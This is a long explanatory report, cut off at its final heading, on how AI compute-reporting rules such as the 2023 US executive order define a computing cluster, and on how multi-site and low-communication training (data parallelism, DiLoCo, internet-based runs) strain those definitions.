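# How AI reporting rules define a computing cluster, and what happens when training is spread over several sites

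## What a computing cluster is and what a reporting rule can count

A computing cluster is a set of machines networked to work on one task. Scientists have used clusters for decades to forecast weather and simulate molecules. The largest ones now train AI models, and since 2023 US officials and legislators have written or proposed several rules requiring owners to report them. Such a rule needs a test for what counts as one cluster. The 2023 executive order on AI, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, set three physical conditions. The machines had to be in a single data centre (co-location), be connected by fast links, and together be capable of a stated computing speed.

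The conditions suited how models were trained at the time. Developers had historically trained each model in one large data centre full of tightly linked chips, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) recount in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Some companies now train a single model across several distant data centres, which makes it unclear whether the sites count as one cluster, several or none.

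### Why training takes thousands of chips

Training a language model means passing text through it in batches, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusting its parameters (the numbers it consists of) after every batch. The arithmetic runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. A single GPU has too little memory to hold a large model and is too slow to train one.

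In *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter. Training takes 4 to 10 times as much memory, because the chips must also hold intermediate results and the pending corrections to each parameter. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so three to seven chips would be enough if memory were the only constraint.

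Training a large model on one GPU would take so long that developers use thousands. Using a speed they measured on one GPU, Avesani and colleagues estimate that a model of about 1.3 billion parameters would need more than three years to process a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), though they call the estimate highly simplified. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is far larger, with 2 trillion parameters, and trained on over 30 trillion tokens, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI.

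Developers therefore divide the work, usually in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, a few chips share the arithmetic inside each layer of the model and must merge their partial results before the next step. In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips handles a consecutive run of layers and passes its output to the next. In data parallelism, whole copies of the model process different text and then average their corrections so that they stay identical.

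These methods load the network very differently. Copies that run in data parallel exchange data as large as the model itself, 200 GB in the example above, but only once per update. Tensor parallelism sends smaller amounts, typically four times per layer for every pass through the model and back. Such frequent exchanges are slow over long distances because light in a fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. A distance of 1,000 km delays each message by 5 milliseconds, whatever the bandwidth. For a model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, tensor parallelism would require 384 exchanges per pass, adding nearly two seconds of delay. Data parallelism would add 5 milliseconds only once or twice per update. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server and use data parallelism over longer distances.

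How far a cluster can reach depends on its interconnect, the network links between chips or machines. The speeds below come from NVIDIA's specifications, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), which describes the network of a cluster Meta is building, and Epoch AI, including a second analysis, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* Speeds are one-way, in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The last column gives the time to send 200 GB once. This is a simplification, since real exchanges send more data and use many links in parallel.

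| Link | Typical speed | Time for 200 GB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one server or rack | 12,000 Gbit/s per chip | 0.13 seconds | NVIDIA |
| Between servers in one building | 400 to 1,600 Gbit/s per chip | 1 to 4 seconds | Epoch AI, NVIDIA |
| Between data-centre regions, private fibre | 800 Gbit/s per port; 16 to 48 million Gbit/s in all | 2 seconds over one port | Meta |
| Business internet line | 10 Gbit/s | 2 minutes 40 seconds | Epoch AI |
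| Home internet, upload | 0.06 Gbit/s | over 7 hours | Epoch AI |

A large run may update the model every few seconds, so the internet lines at the bottom are far too slow for ordinary data parallelism. Low-communication training can make them usable, because the copies exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Slow links also waste expensive hardware. As an engineer explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an account of the company's newest AI data centres, all chips must finish an exchange before any of them can go on, so if one part of the system lags, the others sit idle.

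When the Swiss team behind the Apertus model trained on up to 4,096 GPUs, communication became the main bottleneck once training ran stably, ahead of the peak speed of the chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). After a round of fixes to the software and the network, the largest set-up reached about 80% of the throughput that perfect scaling would give. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports less difficulty with 3,200 Gbit/s for each server, because the chips could send results while they continued computing, unless the model was extremely small. Whether communication slows training depends on the ratio of chip speed to link speed. Both keep rising, and NVIDIA doubled the speed of its links inside the server between its last two chip generations, so a fixed number of gigabits in a legal text will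 become outdated.

The executive order's figure of 100 Gbit/s falls in the wide gap between the speeds of internet lines and data-centre links, so it distinguishes them well. However, it does not distinguish one building from several, because the private fibre between Meta's regions ends in ports about as fast as those that connect servers in a single hall.

Developers still prefer a single campus where they can get one. According to Epoch AI, spreading training over several sites adds points of failure, makes scheduling harder, and requires separate permits in every jurisdiction. Microsoft gives land and electricity as its reasons for using several sites anyway.

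### Speed and total work

The rules use two quantities, the total work of a training run and the speed of hardware. The total work, called *training compute*, is measured in FLOP. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Hardware speed is measured in operations per second, written OP/s. Chip makers write it as FLOPS, where the S stands for "per second", and this is often confused with FLOP.

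The two relate as distance does to speed, with one correction, because no cluster works at its rated speed throughout:

**training compute = peak speed × utilisation × time**

A cluster's peak speed is the sum of the maximum speeds listed on its chips' specification sheets. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other.

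The executive order's thresholds are a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second (OP/s) for a cluster and a total of 10^26 operations for a model. A cluster that only just met the first could reach the second in a month or so. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 0.4 × 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so the run would take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, the value that Epoch AI assumes for a much larger hypothetical run, it would take about 39 days.

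NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 OP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a single GPU would need almost 2,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Reaching 10^20 OP/s takes 25,000 of them. NVIDIA is preparing an installation of 27,500 in Japan with the company Noetra.

Specifying 16-bit numbers matters because chips calculate faster when each number has fewer digits, and developers increasingly train with short formats. In 8-bit numbers the same Rubin GPU reaches 17.5 × 10^15 OP/s, so about 5,700 chips reach 10^20 OP/s. In the 4-bit format that NVIDIA offers for training, fewer than 2,900 chips are enough. If a rule sets a speed threshold without specifying a number format, the number of chips needed to reach it can differ by a factor of almost nine between 16-bit and 4-bit numbers.

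The formula also shows that a speed threshold is only loosely tied to the total number of operations. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed, 10^19 OP/s, reaches the same 10^26 operations in about 290 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of the part cloud companies could play in AI regulation, accepts that the order's threshold would not catch every cluster capable of training the most advanced models. Conversely, a cluster far above the threshold may never train anything. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a cluster threshold applies to merely possessing infrastructure, which the owner may use to run finished models for customers.

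### The chip, the cluster and the model

A rule can apply to the chip, in which case the seller is usually responsible for complying. US export controls, for example, select chips by performance and require the exporter to get a licence to ship them to certain destinations. The authorities learn from the sale who the buyer is, but not where the chips are two years later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the controls assume diversion through third countries can be detected but don't provide the means to detect it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking for exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

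A cluster-level rule applies to whoever owns or operates hardware above a stated speed. The executive order called for such companies to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Often the owner is a compute provider, a company that rents out computing hardware. Lawmakers can then add a know-your-customer duty, which requires the provider to establish who its customer is and what the service is for. Providers already have much of the information needed, because they record chip types, chip-hours and power draw for billing, Ansari notes, though each provider's records cover only its own hardware, and a customer may rent from several providers.

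Under a model-level rule, a developer must report a model when its training compute passes a threshold. The EU AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 operations, and the executive order also had a model-level half. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations counts the same whether the developer used one hall or five sites in five states. Under a cluster-level rule, splitting the hardware across sites can determine whether a report is required, because each of the five sites may fall below the speed threshold when counted separately.

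### Why a regulator may want both reports

Even if the risk lies in the model, one reason to require reports on hardware is that the hardware exists before training starts. Its construction is also hard to overlook, since US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. A rule can also require developers to announce a planned run, as the executive order did, but they can only report what they intend to do, because the training compute isn't final until the run is over.

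Hardware reports also let a regulator roughly check the compute figures that developers declare. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, and Ansari finds that none has set up an independent technical way to verify them. A developer that declares 10^26 operations must have had access to roughly 10^20 OP/s for a month, or to less for longer, and the owner of a cluster that large should appear on the regulator's list of clusters. The check is crude because the regulator knows the cluster's peak speed but has to guess its utilisation.

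The company that owns a cluster may not be the one that trains a model on it. Microsoft owns the Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which serve OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI teams. If OpenAI trained a model there and both kinds of rule applied, Microsoft would report under the cluster-level rule and OpenAI under the model-level rule. A regulator with only the model-level report would depend entirely on the developer to learn where the training took place.

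The chain of companies can be longer than that. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain a US licence. Malaysia, which hosts some of these data centres, plans to make operators disclose how many export-controlled GPUs they import. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the responsible ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in the article added that some operators may themselves know little about the final users, because they supply only the building and the power for other companies' machines. (The trade calls this "colocation", which differs from the co-location of machines in a legal definition.) Depending on the drafting, a duty on "the owner" can therefore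 fall on a landlord, a hardware company or a cloud provider.

Rules that require reports on clusters can cover far too many computers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks for specifications that capture the hardware of concern and leave out the vast majority of computers, which have no part in industrial-scale AI. Adding up chips will not achieve this, because a cloud company may own enough GPUs to pass any threshold while they run unrelated jobs for thousands of customers. A cluster matters to a regulator because its machines can work on one job together. No specification sheet lists that ability, so drafters have used fast links and a shared location as stand-ins for it.

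In a large cluster, no machine has a cable to every other one, so the executive order used the term *transitively connected*, meaning that a chain of qualifying links leads from each machine to every other. Such a chain can run through one hall or across a continent, and only the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre limited its length.

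## How one training run is spread over several sites

In multi-site training, one organisation directs a run on machines in several distant data centres, normally connected by private fibre. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines, usually connected over the internet. Kryś and colleagues associate multi-site training with the largest cloud companies and decentralised training with online communities. Epoch AI calls both "decentralized". Most of the runs below use data parallelism between sites, and they differ mainly in how often the sites exchange results.

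### Data parallelism step by step

Suppose a company trains one model in two data centres. Both begin with identical copies of the model, and every update then takes four steps.

1. Each site takes a share of the next batch of text, in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. It passes the text through its copy and calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter. Each number gives the direction and size of the correction that would make the predictions less wrong.
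3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each site corrects its copy with the average. The copies are identical again, and the next batch can begin.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so distance doesn't reduce model quality. But step 3 can slow training, because the gradient is as large as the model and no site can start the next batch until the exchange is over. Epoch AI calculates that on a home internet line, a single exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days. The run needed some 235,000 exchanges, so training would last around 5,000 years.

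Machines can exchange data less often if the developer uses larger batches. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the right correction, but beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, the estimate hardly improves and most of the extra computing is wasted. Large runs therefore have to update every few seconds, however far apart the machines are.

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a training run spread over several sites would need at a scale no one has built. The data centres would sit beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and house about 3.7 million GPUs with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 OP/s in 8-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, they would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, a hundred times the training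 compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knew of.

Epoch puts the critical batch size for this run at 1.1 billion tokens. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens then takes 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so each gradient is 144,000 GB. A link of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites would carry it in 190 milliseconds, and the signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The exchanges would lengthen training by less than 5%, even if computing stopped during each one.

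Links that fast would be a small part of the total cost. Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computers. Meta's figures for its Prometheus network, which total 16 to 48 million Gbit/s, suggest that capacity on this scale is no longer hypothetical.

The batch size is a less certain assumption. Epoch extrapolated it from published experiments, and the largest batch it cites from a real run is DeepSeek-V3's, at 63 million tokens. Larger datasets allow larger batches, but if the limit stayed at 63 million tokens, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds to compute, barely longer than the exchange.

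For a reporting rule, the size of each site matters as much as the distance between sites. A company that spreads a run because it cannot get 10 gigawatts in one place still ends up with very large sites. The smallest site in Epoch's design has a peak speed of about 5.5 × 10^20 OP/s in 8-bit numbers, more than five times the executive order's threshold for a cluster.

### What companies have done so far

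Google has the longest record of training models across several sites. According to SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip industry, Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that it is unclear how many data centres were used and how far apart they were. Epoch AI also states that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses.

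To train Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, Google used data parallelism to split batches between buildings. Epoch AI suspects, from its own estimate of the model's training compute, that Google used two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on the campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, the best-documented commercial case of training in several data centres involved buildings only a few minutes' walk or drive apart.

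OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was also trained on more than one cluster, but the company has not published the clusters' locations. In a May 2025 test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

The clearest other evidence of training across sites is the construction of networks to connect them. Microsoft intends to use the network between its Fairwater sites for training runs that span several regions, and Meta is linking regions for Prometheus. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. Plans and networks are weaker evidence than a published account of where a finished model was trained.

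The sites are very large. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta can perform about 3 × 10^20 useful operations per second, assuming 8-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which implies a peak near 10^21 operations per second. Epoch expects companies to spread a run across several sites mainly when it needs more than 10 gigawatts.

### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind.

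Each site again starts from the same parameters, here written θ. It then trains alone on its own share of the text for several hundred steps, correcting its copy after each batch without consulting anyone. The copies drift apart. After, say, 500 steps, site 1 holds parameters θ₁, site 2 holds θ₂, and so on up to site k. Each site now subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get the change that has accumulated over the 500 steps, and the sites average these changes:

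**Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]**

Douillard and colleagues treat Δ as if it were a gradient and apply an *outer update* with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Corrections that keep pointing the same way then produce larger steps. Every site receives the result as its new θ, and the next round starts. Subtracting Δ from θ directly would give the average of all the copies, but they found that this worked poorly.

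In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps and communicated 128 times instead of after every step. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing and 16.23 for a single group with an eighth of the computing. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

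DiLoCo appeared to cut traffic by a factor of 500 and also improve the model, but the improvement may not hold generally, because the largest model in the experiments had only 400 million parameters and all the models trained on far more text than is usual for their size. Larger experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) had less favorable results. By Epoch AI's reading, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with anything like 10,000 sites, so this figure is only a rough guide.

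DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. After 500 steps without communication, every site sends a whole model at once, and all of them wait until it arrives. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. With two fragments, each sent every 100 steps, one goes out at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The sites keep training while a fragment is being sent. Each number in a fragment takes up 4 bits instead of 32, apparently without loss of quality.

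The Streaming DiLoCo paper simulated how fast the links would have to be for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. For models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s for all three, far less than the 100 Gbit/s in the executive order. Larger models did not need faster links with Streaming DiLoCo because the computing time per step grows faster than the amount of data to send. The simulation left out the network inside each data centre, and the actual training runs used two copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters.

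In both versions, the sites still have to wait for one another, so a broken chip at one site holds up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes this dependence. A central program called the synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, collects fragments from the sites. It can proceed with a fragment from a single site, but waits briefly for more if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out picks up the current parameters when it returns.

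In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. They used only thousands of chips, but simulated the failures that 1.2 million would suffer if each broke down once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could drop and restore chips. Models trained in the two ways scored about the same on text and image tests.

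*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have. Douillard describes this link speed as achievable with existing internet connections between data centres. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism.

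Machines can also join and leave during a run. In another experiment, a run used four groups of chips throughout and up to twelve more during simulated periods of spare capacity. With all twelve, it finished in 62% of the usual time. A definition that treats a cluster as a fixed set of machines fits such a run badly, because the set may change within a day.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, develops the method further by replacing exact averaging with an approximate version that tolerates delays better. Its tests stop at about a billion parameters. Google has not published a low-communication run anywhere near the size of its commercial models. The method could plausibly work at 10^26 operations, but this is an extrapolation from its consistent results so far.

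### Runs over the internet

Several companies have used these methods to train models on machines that belong to different people. To compare the runs with legal thresholds, one needs their training compute, which for a standard language model is roughly

**training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens**

The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when text passes through the model, and four more when the correction is calculated. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count. Epoch's 10-gigawatt design uses 4 trillion of its 72 trillion at a time, which gives 4.8 × 10^28.)

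In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe their own run, completed by March 2026, and compare it with two earlier ones. One is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained on up to 14 machines with eight GPUs each. The other is Nous Research's Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters. The last two columns show how many times larger each run would have to be to reach the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the executive order.

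| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Distance to 10^25 | Distance to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 167 times | 1,667 times |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 times | 347 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times | 210 times |

INTELLECT-1 used plain DiLoCo with 8-bit updates. Its machines trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for about 8, so they spent 82% of the time training. Based on published test results, Epoch AI judges the model to be on par with a conventionally trained model from the same period that used similar training compute, which suggests that training over the internet did not seriously harm the result, at least at this small scale.

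Covenant-72B came from a more open project. Anyone with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could take part, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run, in exchange for payment through a blockchain. A validating program tested whether each contribution improved the model and selected up to 20 per round. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in their update, using 2 bits for each value. They kept the remainder and added it to the next update. This made the updates 146 times smaller, counting the labels that show where each number belongs.

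Each participant uploaded updates to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there, so their machines never connected to one another directly. Anyone applying a rule based on network links between machines would have to decide whether a shared storage account counts as a link.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange of updates took 70 seconds at no more than 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, which kept the GPUs working 94.5% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the stated compression, which makes one update about 2 GB. Uploading that at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbit/s would take ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU rather than to each participant. Even then, each participant's connection would have been about 4 Gbit/s at most, which is still within the range of internet connections.

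The finished model did well for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. The two models trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of slow links. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so comparable scores suggest that these projects are far behind the leading models.

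Another way to divide the work is to split the model's layers between machines, so that no participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the intermediate results up to a hundredfold.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempted solutions and learns from the ones that score well, is easier to spread over several sites than ordinary training. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which a machine can do without exchanging gradients with other machines, even if its copy of the model is a few updates old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Developers now use much more computing for reinforcement learning than they used to, so the share of a run that requires fast links may shrink.

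Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. But their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch thinks these projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because participants would have to supply an enormous amount of hardware. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 OP/s. At that speed, 100 days of training would yield about 2 × 10^25 operations. People can contribute more hardware when they have strong financial incentives, as they do with Bitcoin. Its network is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre capable of a run of 3 ×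 10^27 operations. From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that the projects could increase their training compute 50- to 5,000-fold.

Covenant-72B allows a first check on the growth rate. Training compute rose eightfold between the INTELLECT-1 report of December 2024 and the Covenant report of March 2026, or about fivefold a year. That would be just enough to keep the gap to the leading models constant. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a single well-funded project could change the rate.

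### Two examples for testing the definitions

Among the real runs, many of the companies' sites are large enough to pass a cluster threshold alone, while the internet runs are too small to pass it even with all their sites counted together. Two invented examples illustrate the arithmetic for runs between these sizes.

In the *three-campus example*, one company owns three campuses, each with a peak speed of 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s, and connects them by fast private fibre. In the *sixty-site example*, sixty sites of 2 × 10^18 OP/s each work together over ordinary internet links. The sixty sites may have one owner or many. In both examples, each site is below 10^20 OP/s but the total is above it. The table gives speeds for operations on 16-bit numbers and assumes 40% utilisation.

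| | Three-campus example | Sixty-site example |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs per site | 15,000 | 500 |
| Combined peak speed | 1.8 × 10^20 OP/s | 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s |
| Time for 10^26 operations, one site alone | 48 days | almost 4 years |
| Time for 10^26 operations, all sites together | 16 days | 24 days |

Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10^26 operations. With batches of 40 million tokens, the three campuses would complete an update every 3.3 seconds. The gradient is 2,000 GB, and a fibre link of 160,000 Gbit/s, a hundredth of the lower figure for Meta's network, would carry it in 0.1 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism is therefore enough, and the owner loses little speed and no model quality. Google's runs and NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km make this example quite realistic.

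The sixty sites would need 5 seconds for the same update, but sending the gradient over a 10 Gbit/s business line would take 27 minutes, which is too slow for data parallelism. With Streaming DiLoCo, each site would send 500 GB in 4-bit numbers over 500 steps, or about 42 minutes. The line could carry the required 1.6 Gbit/s while the chips kept computing. The model would probably be worse than one trained in a single cluster with the same number of operations. Extending Epoch's trend for larger numbers of sites suggests that an equally good model would require about 2.2 times the computing, which would lengthen the run from 24 days to 53.

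By March 2026, no public run had come close to the scale of this example. Lidin and colleagues that month called their run the largest of its kind. Its twenty participants, with eight B200 GPUs each, had a combined peak speed of about 0.8 × 10^18 OP/s even in 8-bit numbers, less than half that of one site in the example. Google's run across four regions used suitable links and methods, but its model was about eighty times smaller than the example's.

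## The 2023 US executive order: one data centre, 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order directed federal agencies to write guidance, assess risks or plan their own use of AI, but section 4.2 imposed duties on private parties. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security) had to report on training, safety tests and the protection of the finished models. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report the hardware.

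### Who had to report, and on what authority

The order required companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large-scale computing cluster to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Because "develop" covers clusters under construction, the government could learn of a cluster before any training started on it.

Renting or using a cluster is not on the list of activities that had to be reported, so a customer would probably not have had to report. A customer with sole control of a whole hall, however, might arguably "possess" its machines. The order did not require owners to name a cluster's users or state what they used it for. But its list of what a report had to contain begins with "including", so the Commerce Department, which had to enforce the duty, could have asked for more.

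The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare US industry to supply the national defence. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, expected debate over whether a president can compel private parties to disclose information by executive order. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that the order went beyond the act's text and history, whose traditional goals are to boost production, build stockpiles and give priority to purchases of tangible goods.

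Commerce set out its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed a permanent rule. One section of the act lets the president require reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the industrial base can supply. An earlier president had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls. The wording is broad, and a list of large clusters resembles an ordinary industrial survey more than reports on safety tests do, so the objection seems weaker against the duty to report hardware than against the duty to report on models. The question was still open when the order was revoked.

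The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duties. The bureau issued a mandatory survey on 26 January. Three days later, the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report their safety tests and their large clusters (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024).

Commerce said it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Companies that only rented out hardware may never have received it, although the order covered them too. Ansari concludes that the order showed that reporting on computing power is administratively feasible, but one confidential survey of known developers only partly supports this. Ansari adds that nobody tested whether companies with a reason to hide something would report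 accurately and completely.

The order's thresholds were provisional and applied only until Commerce set its own. Section 4.2(b) directed Commerce to define the technical conditions for models and clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. In September 2024 Commerce proposed new conditions, which dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre. It had not adopted them when the order ended, so the provisional conditions applied for the whole of the almost 15 months that the order was in force.

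### What the test required

Under the provisional conditions, a cluster was reportable if it contained a set of machines with three properties:

1. The machines stood together "in a single datacenter".
2. They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
3. Their "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

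The same set of machines had to have all three properties. An owner did not meet the threshold if one site had fast links but only its sites combined had enough computing speed. The order has a long list of definitions, including integer and floating-point operations, but it does not define a data centre, a machine or a computing cluster. It also gives no reasons for the three conditions, so readers have to infer what the drafters meant by each one.

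Some later accounts of the test, such as *Governing Through the Cloud* and Ansari, mention only speed and bandwidth. They leave out the requirement of a single data centre, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes. A reader of the shorter versions would conclude that three distant campuses on a fast private network could form one reportable cluster.

### A single data centre

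Without the co-location condition, a cloud company's data centres could all have counted as one cluster because private fibre connects them. The drafters probably wanted to avoid this. They may also have wanted each report to cover a single site, since owners had to state a location. The condition also matched how most developers trained models at the time, although Google was already training Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres.

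The order leaves open whether a data centre is a hall, a building or a whole campus. Suppose a campus has three buildings, each with a peak speed of 0.4 × 10^20 OP/s, connected by fast links. The owner must report the campus if it counts as one data centre, because its total of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s exceeds the threshold, but has nothing to report if each building counts as a separate data centre.

The purpose of the duty favours counting the campus as a whole. Fibre adds almost no delay over such short distances, so neighbouring buildings can train a model together almost as easily as neighbouring halls. On the other hand, the drafters chose "a single datacenter" when they could have written "site" or "campus", and people in the industry use "datacenter" for both a building and a group of buildings. If Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings on one campus, as Epoch AI suspects, it is unclear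 whether the best-documented commercial run of this kind took place in a single datacenter under the definition.

### Links of over 100 Gbit/s

The network condition was probably meant to exclude ordinary computing, such as servers that host websites or store files. Network equipment comes in standard speeds, including 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s. A threshold of "over 100" excludes links of exactly 100 Gbit/s, which were common in general-purpose data centres, and includes the 400 Gbit/s per chip that was usual in large AI clusters.

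However, the order does not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s figure applies to one link, to all the links of one machine or to the network as a whole. A server with eight GPUs, each with its own 50 Gbit/s port, has 400 Gbit/s in total, although no single link exceeds 100 Gbit/s. If the figure applied to the whole network, the condition would exclude almost nothing, since eleven business internet lines of 10 Gbit/s add up to 110 Gbit/s. The most natural reading is probably that each link must exceed 100 Gbit/s, because a transitive chain is made of individual links.

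Manufacturers sometimes quote a link's speed in one direction and sometimes add both directions together, so the same cable may be listed as 100 or 200 Gbit/s. "Machine" is also unclear, since it could mean a chip, a server or a rack whose chips work almost as one computer. The definition chosen determines which links count as connections between machines.

These ambiguities would rarely have affected a leading AI cluster, because its links were fast enough under any interpretation. They matter more for older hardware and for fibre between sites. "Data center networking" could mean a network inside a data centre or any network built with data-centre equipment, including the private fibre between Meta's regions. Which meaning applied did not affect which clusters the order covered, because the machines had to be in one data centre anyway.

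### 10^20 operations per second

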